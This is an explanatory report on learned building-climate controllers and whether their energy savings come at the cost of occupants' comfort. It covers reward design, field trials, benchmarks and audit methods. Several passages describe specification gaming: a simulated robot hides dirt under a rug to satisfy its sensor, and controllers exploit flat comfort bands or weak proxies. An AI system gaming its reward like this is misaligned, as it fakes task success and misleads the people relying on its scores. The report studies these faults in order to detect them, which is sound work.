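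A comfort score calculated from outdoor weather is the same whether the living room is at 15 or 21 °C, unless another input reflects conditions indoors. Zaregarizi and Yavari fixed air speed and activity, varied clothing only by season, and don't specify where the radiant temperature came from. If it also came from outdoors, the comfort term adds the same amount to every policy's total over the year, and the ranking of policies depends only on energy and the effect on the grid. A constant term is unhackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition, because no policy can gain from it. But nothing then counters the energy and grid terms, so a controller that could switch off the air conditioning would get no comfort reward for keeping the home cool.

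Zaregarizi and Yavari argue that outdoor temperature was the best single reading available at every step, since outdoor conditions affect those indoors. That is true, but a reward has to include a signal that the controller's actions can change. They also consider their comparison between PMV and a simpler comfort penalty valid because all the learned controllers used the same substitute. Using the same substitute made the comparison even-handed but not informative, since neither comfort term could be used to distinguish a good policy from a bad one.

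The results fit this reading. With identical weights, the PMV controller's electricity cost was 15% higher than the rule-based controller's, compared with 11% higher for the controller with the simpler penalty. The PMV controller caused smaller jumps in electricity demand than two other learned controllers, which the paper attributes to the physics in the PMV controller's reward. However, that reward also put a weight of 0.2 on the grid, while the others had 0 and 0.1. None of the five reported measures covers indoor comfort. Zaregarizi and Yavari describe their comfort signal as a proxy and recommend repeating the work with indoor temperatures.

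An earlier controller used a temperature that it could change too easily. Naug, Quiñones-Grueiro and Biswas (2020), in *A Relearning Approach to Reinforcement Learning for control of Smart Buildings*, worked with data from a three-storey building on their university campus. A central unit supplies fresh air at a roughly neutral temperature, and separate units in each zone heat or cool it further to the setpoints that occupants choose. The learned controller sets only the temperature of the central supply air. If *Δ* is the difference in degrees Fahrenheit between its chosen supply setpoint and the occupants' average setpoint, the comfort reward is

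1 / (*Δ* + 1) for *Δ* up to 10, and −*Δ* above that

The controller gets the full comfort reward of 1 by choosing a supply air setpoint equal to the average temperature occupants want, before any air has reached a room. The reward falls to 0.5 when the two differ by 1 °F and to 0.09 when they differ by 10 °F. Beyond that, it drops to about −10. The controller can learn from this to keep the supply air near the temperature people want, and never more than 10 °F from it, but it can't learn whether anyone is comfortable. If the unit in one office failed and the room cooled to 15 °C, the comfort reward would hardly change.

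This design is reasonable because the zone units control the rooms, so occupants may have been comfortable whatever the central unit did. The comfort term kept the supply air from becoming extreme, which also helped limit energy use. When Naug and colleagues did not retrain the controller each week, it supplied air that was too cool in cold weather, and heating energy rose by 55% because the zone units had to make up the difference. The retrained version cut heating energy by 7% and cooling energy by 13%, according to models fitted to the building's records. However, Naug and colleagues also judged comfort by how close the supply setpoint was to the occupants' average, so their claim that the savings did not sacrifice comfort is not based on room temperatures.

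### Ordinary mistakes, and who finds them

Most of this evidence comes from simulations or from working through the formulas. Le Coz and colleagues observed controllers moving to the lowest allowed temperature, but the threshold, occupancy and averaging examples show what a reward permits without documenting a controller's effect on people. Jang and colleagues note that many studies of building control rely on simulation because real buildings are hard to access. The occupied house in Indiana did become cold under a learned controller, but the cause was a weight near zero rather than a faulty measure.

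These problems could be seen as ordinary design errors, which people find and fix as they do in other software. Much of the evidence supports this view. Le Coz and colleagues noticed the problem and changed the reward, and Zaregarizi and Yavari identified both the error in their own design and its remedy. The repairs are also simple: a target inside the band, a penalty that starts at zero and rises smoothly, a separate limit for each room, and an indoor thermometer.

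In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026), a simulated robot earned its reward from a sensor that registered dirt as gone when the robot covered it with a rug. The robot learned to cover the dirt and put none of it in the bin. Osei then added a penalty for the two known exploits, along with examples of proper cleaning, and the robot disposed of two of the four pieces without covering any. The fix worked only because Osei knew what to penalise. The final sensor score was 23 both before and after the fix, so someone watching only that score would not have noticed the fault or its correction.

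Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, argues that reward hacking is a structural result of trusting an uncertain reward, "not merely an engineering flaw". Singha proposes reducing the reward wherever several estimates of it differ. That may help with noisy human ratings, but it would not prevent a controller from exploiting the flat part of a comfort band, where every estimate of the penalty is zero.

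More capable optimisers give more reason to doubt a comfort objective. In four of the nine cases in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, behaviour changed abruptly as the learners became more capable. A building's owner could therefore use a weak controller with a faulty reward for years, see no harm, and discover the fault only after an upgrade. A thermostat's comfort band may have worked well for decades only because no optimiser was exploiting it.

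The engineer is therefore right that these faults are easy to fix, but too confident that people will find them. Jang and colleagues checked comfort with the same threshold they used in training, Naug and colleagues checked it with the same supply temperature they used in training, and Zaregarizi and Yavari reported no comfort result. Finding such a fault requires a measurement that the controller was not trained on, and someone has to plan that measurement before installation.

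Replacing the weight with a hard limit doesn't remove this need, because a limit that relies on a faulty occupancy sensor will still let a room go cold while someone is in it.

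## Whether savings in real buildings cost occupants comfort

A field trial, unlike a simulation, has occupants who can notice that the rooms have become colder even when the controller's own score is good. Researchers who report savings from these trials often say that comfort stayed the same or improved, but people disagree about how much to trust this claim.

A better controller may reduce energy use and discomfort together because ordinary controls waste so much energy. A building that heats empty rooms all weekend, or cools air and then reheats it, is far from the trade-off frontier, as the ordinary PI controller was in the Brussels house. But part of the reported saving may come from a lower standard of service, with cooler rooms in winter and warmer ones in summer. The owner could have made that saving by adjusting the thermostat. Both effects can occur in the same building at once,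 so a trial has to record indoor conditions under both the old and new controllers to separate them.

### What the field trials measured

Khabbazi and colleagues reviewed 104 papers describing 206 tests of MPC and RL in real buildings. They concluded that 71% of the papers used methods that may give unreliable savings, for three reasons:

- **A simulated baseline.** Some researchers compared the new controller's measured energy use with a model of the old one. Such models are often wrong by 10–20%, about as much as the saving they are supposed to detect.
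- **Control of only part of a building.** In commercial buildings, these tests reported average energy savings of 27%, compared with 13% for whole buildings. A cooler room draws heat from its neighbours, which none of the 46 part-building papers counted in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026) accounted for.
- **A test of less than a week.** The new controller starts with warm walls and floors, lets them cool, and hands back a colder building that the old controller then has to reheat. In homes, cost savings averaged 57% in tests shorter than a week and 22% in longer ones.

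After removing these tests, Khabbazi and colleagues had 53 left. Average savings were 16% on cost and 22% on energy in homes, and 13% on cost and 15% on energy in commercial buildings. They weighted each result by the length of the test, so a 90-day test counts nine times as much as a ten-day one. Individual energy results ranged from a slight increase in use to a saving of 60%.

These filters make the energy figures more trustworthy, but none of them measures comfort. Researchers who measure a baseline usually correct for the weather, for example with heating degree-days, which depend on the outdoor temperature. If the new controller keeps the rooms a degree cooler than the old one did, that correction doesn't remove the effect on energy use, so the reported saving includes it.

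The review does not count how many trials measured comfort. In its summary tables, only five of the 104 entries give a result for comfort or room temperature:

| Building | Length | Comfort result | Energy result |
|---|---|---|---|
| School in Granada | 43 days | Improved | 33% less |
| Small test building in Mauritius | Under a day | Closer to target temperature | More efficient |
| Open-plan office in Indiana | 19 days | 23% less dissatisfaction | More energy |
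| Office in Dübendorf, Switzerland | 49 days | 68% fewer temperature violations | About the same |
| Climate chamber in Seoul | Under a day | PPD 11% lower | Not listed |

The school is the clearest case in which both energy use and discomfort fell. In the Indiana office, better comfort took more energy. The Swiss result relies on a simulated baseline.

More trials than these five must have recorded comfort. For instance, the tables give only a cost saving for a 38-day cooling test in an Indiana house, but *Humidity-Aware Model Predictive Control for Residential Air Conditioning* (2024), which describes a cooling trial of the same length, reports one complaint of mild discomfort and a calculated total of about two hours of mild discomfort. The averages of 16% and 13% still can't show whether occupants were as comfortable as before. Khabbazi and colleagues' advice for future trials covers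 the baseline, the part of the building, the length of the test, deployment costs and context such as climate and insulation, but not the reporting of indoor temperatures.

### One house, with the indoor temperature taken out

Mulayim and colleagues did report them. They tested RL and MPC in a 208 m² house in Indiana, built in the 1920s, with a heat pump and an electric backup heater. After discarding days with missing data or interruptions, they had 23 days for each learned controller and 65 for the ordinary thermostat. The thermostat and MPC ran in the winter of 2022–23 and RL ran two winters later, so the researchers had to correct for the weather.

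They fitted a straight line to each controller's daily energy use:

*E* = *β* × (*x* − *x*₀)

In the first version, *x* is the average outdoor temperature. The slope *β* is negative because heating uses more energy on colder days, and *x*₀ is the temperature at which the heating stops. All three controllers share the same *x*₀, so a controller's saving is 1 − *β*controller / *β*thermostat, whatever the weather.

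This version credits a controller for keeping the house cooler. In the second version, *x* is the outdoor temperature minus the indoor temperature, so a controller gets credit only for using less electricity to keep the house equally warm relative to the outdoors.

| | Thermostat | MPC | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9 °C | 19.1 °C | 18.3 °C |
| Average PPD | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |
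| Saving, corrected for outdoor temperature | – | 18.1% | 20.9% |
| 95% confidence interval | – | 4.4–30.9% | 2.6–38.4% |
| Saving, also corrected for indoor temperature | – | 11.3% | 8.0% |
| 95% confidence interval | – | 7.3–15.2% | 4.1–11.9% |

RL did better in the first comparison and MPC in the second, but neither difference is statistically significant, so the trial doesn't establish which is better. It does give good evidence that both saved energy, and that both savings shrink when the cooler rooms are not counted.

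The second fit also gives a rough split of the savings between better operation of the equipment and a colder house. For a day that averages 0 °C outdoors, it predicts 51.6 kWh for the thermostat and 40.0 kWh for RL if each keeps the house at its usual temperature. RL would have used 47.5 kWh if it had held the thermostat's 19.9 °C. So about 4.1 kWh of the 11.6 kWh saved came from better operation and about 7.5 kWh from the colder house. MPC saved 9.4 kWh, with 5.8 kWh from better operation and 3.6 kWh from lower temperatures.

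That split gives both controllers somewhat too little credit, because the occupants had asked for part of the temperature drop. Their schedule was 18 °C from midnight to 6 a.m. and 20 °C for the rest of the day, an average of 19.5 °C. The thermostat had kept the house warmer than that. At 19.5 °C, the same fit gives savings of about 15% for MPC and 12% for RL. An ordinary thermostat that followed the schedule would have saved about 4%.

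On one cold day, the learned controllers operated better partly by switching on the backup heater only once each, while the thermostat did so three times. The backup heater turns electricity directly into heat, which is much less efficient than using the heat pump. The thermostat used 92.9 kWh that day, MPC used 85 kWh and RL used 79.4 kWh, but RL generally kept the house one or two degrees below what the occupants had requested.

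The evidence on comfort is weaker than the evidence on energy. Mulayim and colleagues calculated PPD with fixed assumptions about clothing and activity, so it only restates the indoor temperature. The researchers considered comfort acceptable under MPC, whereas RL led to the three complaints already described. Those complaints are consistent with the lower temperatures under RL, but so few from one household can't show how much each degree affected comfort.

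The trial would pass all three of Khabbazi and colleagues' filters because it covered a whole house, lasted more than a week and used a measured baseline. A sound energy result can therefore include a large saving from cooler rooms, although one house can't show how much cooler rooms contribute to the review's average savings.

### How much a 5% allowance saves

Other results from Shi and colleagues suggest that only a small part of the 20.5% saving in the Lausanne lecture hall came from the 5% of time spent outside the comfort band. Compared with a looser setting in the same hall, the 5% setting used 5% more energy and had about 40% fewer violations.

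Their simulations of three buildings during the two weeks around peak heating demand show the pattern more fully. Each column gives the saving relative to the building's default controller at a different target for the share of time outside the band.

| Building | 1.25% target | 5% target | 20% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | 29.0% | 30.1% | 31.8% |
| School | 8.9% | 11.2% | 13.9% |
| Office | 23.0% | 27.1% | 29.6% |

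Controllers achieve most of the saving while keeping rooms inside the comfort band almost all the time. Relaxing the target from 1.25% to 20% adds three to seven percentage points to the saving.

The size of the saving seems to depend more on the default controller. The default in the Brussels house barely lowered the temperature when nobody was in. The school's default already lowered it to 18 °C during unoccupied hours and started warming the building two hours before people arrived, or four hours on Mondays. The learned controller saved nearly three times as much in the house as in the school. The buildings differ in many other ways, but we would expect this result if much of the saving came from correcting poor timetables.

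These figures are reasonable evidence for the first answer, but few violations don't prove that occupants gave up nothing. In the school, the default aimed for 22 °C during occupied hours, a degree above the lower limit. The learned controller let the temperature fall towards 21 °C, which didn't count as a violation. The warmer air in the lecture hall didn't count either. Whether occupants lost any comfort depends on whether it is judged against the band or against the temperature they were used to.

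Shi and colleagues measured comfort in the hall as the average of four wall sensors, so their trial can't show whether anyone minded the warmer air. The trial also lasted only six days, too short to pass Khabbazi and colleagues' filter. Shi and Jones's field test of the kelvin-hour budget can't settle whether savings cost occupants comfort either, because they did not match the energy figures for weather.

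### Finding the waste

The case that savings don't reduce comfort is strongest when researchers can identify the waste they removed. *Prime Time for Model-Predictive Control?*, a paper by Pritoni, Kim and colleagues for the American Council for an Energy-Efficient Economy's 2026 conference, describes four field studies of MPC in California between 2022 and 2025. The controllers responded to fictitious electricity prices that changed during the day, so the cost savings are what the owners would have saved if they had paid those prices.

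| Site | What MPC controlled | Cost saving | What the researchers report about comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| One house | Car charger, air conditioner, dryer, dishwasher | 50–70% | Limit in the controller |
| Six small commercial buildings | Heat pumps | About 10% | Improved by heating before people arrived |
| One large office | Air handlers, heat pump, terminal units | 50–60% | Steadier temperatures than before |
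| University campus | Chillers and a cold-water tank | About 10% | No effect allowed on the buildings' own HVAC |

The savings are percentages of the cost of running the controlled equipment. In the house, that includes charging a car, which can wait until electricity is cheap without making anyone warm or cold, so we can infer little about the air conditioning from a large saving there. On the campus, the controller decided when to make and store cold water, and was not supposed to affect the systems that used it. If it didn't affect them, the saving came from timing and did not reduce occupants' comfort.

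The large office, with about 5,600 m² of floor space, is the most informative of the four. Its old controls cooled the air centrally and then reheated some of it to keep a minority of the offices comfortable. MPC adjusted the fan speeds and air temperatures to reduce this simultaneous cooling and heating. It used roughly 50–60% less energy in summer, and Pritoni and colleagues report that it kept temperatures within more consistent limits than the default controller.

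This could plausibly save a lot of energy without making anyone uncomfortable. But the reheating was meant to keep a few offices from getting too cold. A building average could improve while those offices got worse, so the most important result is the temperature in each of them before and after. Pritoni and colleagues' results table lists no temperatures, complaints or test lengths for any of the sites.

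A learned controller may be needed only temporarily to remove waste. *Why Has Advanced Commercial HVAC Control Not Yet Achieved Its Promise?* (Henze, Kircher and Braun, 2024) describes a trial in an office at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Over 31 days of mild spring and autumn weather, MPC reduced the energy use of the rooftop heating and cooling units by about 40%, with satisfactory comfort. The laboratory's engineers then wrote simple schedules that imitated MPC, and these achieved much of the same saving.

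That is evidence that existing controls waste energy, but also that learned control is not the only way to recover it. Le Coz and colleagues found similar evidence in simulated flats, where learned control saved little once the conventional controller was well tuned. Once a building has good schedules and no longer heats and cools at the same time, there is less waste left to cut without affecting comfort, so further savings are more likely to come from changing the indoor temperature.

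The usual summary of a trial gives little information about occupant comfort. For example, Khabbazi and colleagues list a 90-day test of reinforcement learning from 2022, in a university building and a mixed-use commercial building in the United States, with energy savings of 9–13% against a measured baseline but no comfort result. This appears to be Google and DeepMind's trial on commercial cooling systems. The savings are believable because they are modest and the test was long.

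A learned controller can also fail to keep people comfortable even when comfort is part of its objective. In *Designing reinforcement learning algorithms for building HVAC control*, Guo, Ham and colleagues (2025) compared nine days of RL control with 22 days of rule-based control in a 60 m² room set up as an office. Heated mannequins stood in for six workers, and the researchers released about 112 litres of carbon dioxide an hour to imitate their breathing. RL kept conditions comfortable in some situations but not in others. Using mannequins made the test repeatable, but it meant the researchers could not collect occupants' own reports of comfort.

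### Complaints and commercial claims

Companies that sell these controllers have a strong reason to avoid making occupants uncomfortable. Henze and colleagues report that James Dice, founder of the building-technology firm Nexus Labs, thinks the industry has to deliver "painless savings". They say a few complaints from occupants or one frustrated building operator can end a project, however much energy it saves.

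This pressure somewhat supports the first answer, since a controller that made an office noticeably cold would probably not last. It also biases the sample of published trials and sales examples, because a project that ends after a month of complaints is less likely to become one. And an office that is a degree cooler all winter may produce no complaints, particularly if nobody knows that the controller has changed.

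Companies often report larger savings than those measured in the more reliable trials. Vince Cushing, the chief executive of QCoefficient, told a 2023 workshop that the company could consistently cut electricity bills by 30% or more, according to Henze and colleagues. That is more than twice the 13% average cost saving in the commercial trials that passed Khabbazi and colleagues' filters. QCoefficient controls large buildings, including skyscrapers in Chicago and New York. Some of them may face high charges for peak demand, which a controller can reduce without lowering total energy use.

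However, QCoefficient typically does this by changing room temperature setpoints. Henze and colleagues say it can optimise for energy, cost, peak demand, emissions and indoor air quality, among other things, but they report no comfort result alongside the 30%. A customer would need to compare room temperatures before and after to know how much of the lower bill came from better operation and shifting energy use to cheaper hours, and how much came from keeping rooms warmer in summer and cooler in winter.

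Research summaries also need to be checked against the results. Pritoni and colleagues' abstract says energy costs fell by up to 80% "while maintaining or improving occupant comfort". In their results, the largest cost saving is 70%, and 80% is the largest cut in electricity use during the six most expensive hours of the day. A controller is most likely to let room temperatures drift during those hours, so a daily average could hide any discomfort. The temperature at the end of the expensive period would be a better test.

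## Testing the trade-off before a controller is installed

In a simulator, a tester can repeat the same cold week exactly and change only the controller, which is impossible in a real building. A comparison by the U.S. Department of Energy (2023) lists this as an advantage of simulated buildings, along with speed, low risk and flexibility, and lists realism as the only advantage of real buildings.

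The tester also has to choose a baseline, and that choice can matter more than the new controller. Blum, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Building optimization testing framework (BOPTEST) for simulation-based benchmarking of control strategies*, cite a study in which good conventional controls used about two-thirds less energy than poor ones, but only 12–14% less than average ones.

### What three benchmarks measure

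BOPTEST, the set that includes the Brussels house, has detailed physical models of buildings and their equipment, each with built-in controls that serve as a baseline. Its standard tests last two weeks and cover peak, typical or mixed heating and cooling. For a building with *N* zones, its two discomfort scores are

thermal discomfort = (1/*N*) × Σ ∫ [max(*L* − *T*, 0) + max(*T* − *U*, 0)] d*t*

air-quality discomfort = (1/*N*) × Σ ∫ max(*C* − *C*max, 0) d*t*

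where Σ adds up the zones and the integral runs over the test period. The first score is the usual count of kelvin-hours outside the comfort band, averaged over the zones. The second does the same in ppm-hours for each zone's CO2 concentration *C* above a limit *C*max. If one room in a five-zone office spends three hours at 1,400 ppm against a limit of 1,000, and the others stay within the limit, the office scores 3 × 400 / 5 = 240 ppm-hours per zone.

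*Core KPI Specification and Calculation*, from IBPSA, the international association of building simulation researchers behind BOPTEST, includes energy use, cost, emissions and peak demand among its measures. BOPTEST does not combine the scores into a ranking. Blum and colleagues leave it to owners, operators and occupants to decide whether a lower bill is worth the added discomfort.

People may design a controller differently depending on what a benchmark scores. *Online Identification Can Replace a Floor-Plan Prior on Unseen Buildings* (2026) describes a controller built for a competition that did not score air quality. BOPTEST does score it, so when the designers moved the controller there, they added a minimum airflow and a damper control that responds to CO2 at 800 ppm.

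| Benchmark | What it simulates | Comfort and air-quality scores | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOPTEST | Single buildings, some with several zones | Kelvin-hours and ppm-hours, averaged over zones | In the 2021 version: forecast errors, sensor noise, more than one weather year |
| Sinergym | EnergyPlus buildings in different climates | In published tests: share of time outside the band and average deviation | CO2, in those tests |
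| CityLearn | Groups of buildings, one zone each | Share of time outside the band and size of deviations | Air quality, humidity, differences between rooms |

CityLearn predicts each building's indoor temperature with a neural network instead of a physics simulation. *CityLearn v2* recommends CityLearn for quick comparisons between controllers and suggests more detailed simulators for exact energy figures. An owner who wants to know whether a corner office will be cold, or the air stale, needs a different tool.

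### Step 1: retrain at a range of weights

To draw the trade-off frontier, the tester retrains the controller at about a dozen weights, from very low to very high, and plots energy against discomfort for each. If comfort is a limit, the tester varies the comfort band or the kelvin-hour budget instead.

Testing the trade-off is practical in simulation. Liebeskind and colleagues trained one copy of their SAC learner in about 11 minutes on a single graphics processor, so training five copies at each of twelve weights would take about 11 hours. Searching for good training settings at each weight takes much longer. They chose their settings using five two-week periods, kept five others for the final test, and trained on days outside all ten. Without that separation, a tester may pick settings that happen to suit the test weather.

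The CityLearn developers report a small sweep in which they varied a learned controller's penalty for cooling one simulated home below its setpoint.

| Overcooling penalty | Discomfort (Kh) | Electricity (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 201.8 | 384.8 |
| 3 | 195.7 | 373.0 |
| 6 | 315.9 | 352.5 |
| 12 | 399.6 | 338.1 |

A penalty of 3 gives lower energy use and less discomfort than a penalty of 1, so the first row isn't on the frontier. After that, each kilowatt-hour saved adds about 6 Kh of discomfort. Someone who published only the first and last rows could report a 12% saving and an average deviation below 1.5 °C, which both sound good, even though discomfort had nearly doubled. The penalty was meant to prevent one kind of discomfort, but the controller avoided the penalty by leaving the home too warm.

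Liebeskind and colleagues compare two controllers' frontiers by counting how many of one controller's results the other's frontier equals or beats on both energy and discomfort. The MPC frontier equaled or beat 17 of DDPG's 24 results, and the DDPG frontier equaled or beat 3 of MPC's 24. The count includes only weights at which every controller heated the house.

### Step 2: compare controllers at equal discomfort

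Suppose a supplier offers controller B to replace controller A. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Controller | Energy | Discomfort |
|---|---|---|
| A, as installed | 100 kWh | 10 Kh |
| B | 92 kWh | 30 Kh |
| A, retuned | 90 kWh | 30 Kh |

Controller B uses 92 kWh, 8% less than the 100 kWh used by the old controller, A, but it allows 30 kelvin-hours (Kh) of discomfort compared with A's 10 Kh. When the tester lowers A's comfort weight until it also reaches 30 Kh, A uses only 90 kWh. B therefore uses 2 kWh more than A at the same level of discomfort, and the owner could save more energy by keeping A and lowering its comfort weight.

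The tester should run A at 30 Kh instead of estimating the result from nearby points. If A uses 94 kWh at 20 Kh and 88 kWh at 40 Kh, a straight line between them gives 91 kWh at 30 Kh. Frontiers usually curve below such lines, so the estimate tends to overstate A's energy use and bias the comparison towards B. The comparison is also worth repeating at 10 Kh, because B might do better there.

If A is an ordinary thermostat, the tester can lower its heating setpoint until its discomfort matches B's. If B is a closed product, the buyer can ask the supplier for results at three or four comfort settings. With results at only one setting, the buyer can't tell whether energy savings come from better control or colder rooms.

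Retuning is unnecessary when one controller does better on both discomfort and cost. In Blum and colleagues' demonstration in the Brussels house, model predictive control (MPC) cut discomfort by up to 90.8% and cost by up to 27.2% compared with the built-in controller, although the MPC had perfect forecasts.

### Step 3: report every room and the worst hours

Two controllers can have the same average discomfort even if one leaves a single room much colder than the rest. Suppose controllers A and B both average 30 kelvin-hours (Kh) of discomfort per zone in a five-room office over two weeks. Every room has 30 Kh under A, while under B four rooms have none and the fifth has 150 Kh, which is equivalent to being 1.5 K too cold for 100 working hours.

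BOPTEST's thermal score is the same in both cases, but testers can download the temperature of each zone and calculate their own scores. A useful report gives the kelvin-hours in every room, the largest deviation, and the longest continuous period outside the band. *Unmasking the Role of Remote Sensors in Comfort, Energy and Demand Response* adds that percentage scores don't measure how far a room is from the setpoint its user requested. For example, a room can stay inside the band all day and still be two degrees colder than its occupant requested.

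The tester also has to cover the season when occupants are least comfortable. BOPTEST centres its peak tests on the day with the highest heating or cooling load, but a heating-only house may be least comfortable on a sunny day in May. A full-year run would include that day.

### Step 4: use a comfort measure from outside the training

A controller can be expected to do well on the measure it was trained to improve. Wang and colleagues compared their controller, whose reward weights vary with outdoor temperature, with two others trained on BOPTEST's own scores, combined as cost + 10 × thermal discomfort. Good BOPTEST results from those two show that training worked, but are not a separate check on comfort.

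A held-out measure is one that is not used in the reward or in choosing the training settings. Manjavacas and colleagues could have used one with almost no extra effort, because their simulated office already calculated the predicted percentage dissatisfied (PPD) at every step. Their reward used only temperature and power, and they reported only temperature-based comfort results. A rise in PPD would show a room drifting towards the edge of its comfort band before any kelvin-hours accumulated outside it.

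The second measure needs to use information that the first does not, such as CO2, humidity or the temperature of the walls and windows. PPD adds little when clothing and activity are fixed, as in the Indiana house. It also matches occupants' actual comfort votes poorly, so it is better as a warning than as a target. If the designer starts adjusting the controller to improve PPD, the tester needs a new held-out measure.

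### Step 5: remove the comfort term

Next, the tester sets the comfort weight to zero. An RL controller then has to be trained again, because a finished policy no longer uses its reward. The tester can rerun an MPC controller immediately with the new weight.

If the rooms become much colder, the comfort term was affecting the controller's decisions. The Brussels house passes this test, since its heating stayed off at very low weights. If almost nothing changes, the term may contain a quantity that the controller can't influence, like the PMV that Zaregarizi and Yavari calculated from outdoor temperature. Mild weather or a separate safety rule that keeps the rooms warm could also explain the result. Repeating the test in January with the safety rule switched off would separate these possibilities.

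The tester can also remove one room's comfort term from the reward at a time and retrain the controller. If the corner office is just as cold with its term as without it, the term was not improving comfort for whoever works there. RL results vary between training runs, so a change can be attributed to the term only if it is larger than the usual difference between runs with the same setup.

### Step 6: make the conditions worse

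A controller that works in ordinary weather with perfect data may fail in other conditions. BOPTEST's 2021 version uses one typical weather year for each building, and typical years tend to leave out extremes. IBPSA's *Additional KPI Specification and Calculation* has notation for equipment faults, but none of the core scores measures how a controller copes with one. The tester has to add the difficult cases:

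- **Heatwaves and cold spells.** Use weather records from a real extreme, with forecasts that are sometimes wrong.
- **Sensor faults.** Make one thermometer read 1 K too high. The controller will hold the room at 20 °C while recording 21 °C, so 100 working hours add 100 Kh that the sensor can't show. The simulator has the true temperature, and the score should use it.
- **Wrong timetables.** Move people's arrival two hours earlier, or leave someone at home all day, without telling the controller.
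- **Power cuts.** CityLearn can generate these at random from local reliability figures. At 1.5 cuts a year, a two-week test has only about a 6% chance of including one, so the tester should schedule one.

Unfamiliar weather reduces performance. When Manjavacas and colleagues trained a controller in Arizona's climate and tested it in Washington's, its average penalty was 14% larger than that of a controller trained in Washington. A controller can also fail to adjust to a planned change. The comfort band in their office moved up by about three degrees in June, but the learned controller often kept the office below the new minimum, by as much as 2.4 °C. Training one controller on three climates in turn didn't solve the weather problem, because it lost some of what it had learned from the earlier ones. The tester should therefore repeat every test after each retraining.

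The standard score can also miss a timetable error. Wang and colleagues give the occupied hours in the Brussels house as 7 a.m. to 8 p.m. Blum and colleagues describe nearly the opposite on weekdays, with the family at home before 7 a.m. and after 8 p.m. If the simulator followed Blum and colleagues' timetable, Wang and colleagues' reward favoured 22.5 °C while the house was empty and 21 °C, the lower edge of the band, while the family was at home. Thermal discomfort was still almost zero because both temperatures are within the band at those times. A chart of temperature against occupancy would reveal such a mismatch.

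### What each test would catch

| Test | Would catch | Would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Range of weights | A weight at which small changes have large effects | Anything the discomfort score leaves out |
| Equal discomfort | Savings that come from colder rooms | Colder rooms that are still inside the band |
| Every room and the worst hours | A neglected room, or a short severe spell | Stale air, and cold spots within a zone |
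| Held-out measure | Drift to the edge of the band; a closed damper, if the measure is CO2 | A mistake that both measures share, such as the same wrong timetable |
| No comfort term | A comfort term that the controller can't influence | A working term with the wrong band or weight |
| Worse conditions | Dependence on good forecasts, sensors and timetables | Problems that nobody thought to simulate |

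A controller that closes the damper in January would score well on the first three tests. If there is time for only one test beyond the equal-discomfort comparison, a held-out measure that includes CO2 is probably the best choice for a controller that can change the outdoor air supply.

### Simulated people are too predictable

Some benchmarks improve on a fixed timetable by simulating occupants who respond to the controller. *CityLearn v2* takes its override curves from winter records of Quebec homes. It cites a case study in which 7 of 20 occupants raised their setpoints with no apparent link to temperature or any other recorded condition. But its method keeps only homes where people were clearly more likely to turn up the heating when it was colder. This makes the model easier to fit but leaves out the people who are hardest to predict.

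In one simulation of ten Montreal homes, electricity use during demand-response events fell by about 17%, and overrides became less frequent as the controllers trained in the homes whose results were shown. This is evidence that the controllers learned to suit the simulated occupants. Unlike real people, those occupants can't give up or buy an electric heater. Their overrides also depend only on temperature, so they never react to stale air.

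### Asking why the controller did it

Testers can also examine the policy itself. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues, 2026) describes taking a learned controller from simulation to an occupied house. The paper states that operators and occupants both need explanations of the controller's decisions, and that a neural-network policy may need extra analysis before anyone can interpret its decisions.

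The simplest analysis changes one input and holds the rest constant. If CO2 rises from 600 to 1,500 ppm and the damper command stays the same, the policy is not responding to CO2. This test is quick and catches a serious fault, but it can mislead when inputs normally change together, since a full meeting room with low CO2 may never have occurred in training. MPC is easier to examine because each plan includes predicted temperatures, so a tester can see whether a cold room was part of the plan or the result of a prediction error.

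An accurate explanation of a policy can also fail to show whether occupants are comfortable. A policy might leave the corner office cold because it is freezing outside and electricity is expensive, and a ranking of its inputs would correctly put outdoor temperature and price at the top. To find out whether the person in that office is cold, the tester has to run the simulation and check the room's temperature.

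Another method is to fit a short set of rules that imitates the policy. If the rules match the policy in 95% of the 1,344 quarter-hour steps in a two-week test, they still differ from it for nearly 17 hours, which could all fall on the coldest mornings.

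## Auditing the trade-off in an occupied building

The energy saved by a new controller is the difference between what the building used and what it would have used under the old controller, with the same weather and occupants. A meter measures only the first figure, so an auditor has to estimate the second. The auditor also has to find out whether people were as comfortable as they would have been under the old controller.

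### What the old controller would have used

The usual method, which Gondian and Thiery (2026), in *Validation of methods to estimate the uncertainty of buildings energy savings*, set out, starts with about a year of daily readings from before the change. The auditor fits a formula that links energy use to the weather, then applies it to the weather after the change. For a building that only needs heating, a simple version is

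expected daily energy = *b* + *h* × max(0, *T*₀ − *T*outdoor)

where *b* is the energy used whatever the weather, *T*₀ is the outdoor temperature below which the heating starts, and *h* is the extra energy for each degree below that.

Suppose the January office has a *b* of 100 kWh, an *h* of 20 kWh and a *T*₀ of 16 °C. On a day that averages 6 °C, the old controller should use 300 kWh. If the meter reads 270 kWh under the new one, the saving is 30 kWh, or 10%. But if the new controller keeps the office 1 °C cooler, the heating starts at an outdoor temperature of about 15 °C. The old controller would have used 280 kWh at the same indoor temperature, so 20 of the 30 kWh saved came from colder rooms.

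Correcting for the weather makes a large difference when estimating energy savings. Gondian and Thiery simulated 3,000 French homes over six years without changing the buildings, so a perfect method would have found no saving. Predictions of a year's energy use were wrong by 5.9% on average without a weather correction, and by 1.3% with a formula that included temperature and sunshine. Real buildings are harder to predict than these simulated homes, whose residents never opened a window. The published results also leave out holidays.

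The stated margin of error can also be too narrow. Gondian and Thiery cite *Evaluation of Methods to Assess the Uncertainty in Estimated Energy Savings* (2019), which tested such margins on real commercial buildings. Even with the best method, the 95% range contained the true annual figure only 71% of the time. One likely reason is that days of unusually high energy use often follow one another, so a year of readings contains less information than 365 unrelated ones. Some of the buildings may also have changed between the two years. Gondian and Thiery's method allows for runs of similar days, and in their simulations its ranges contained the true figure close to 95% of the time.

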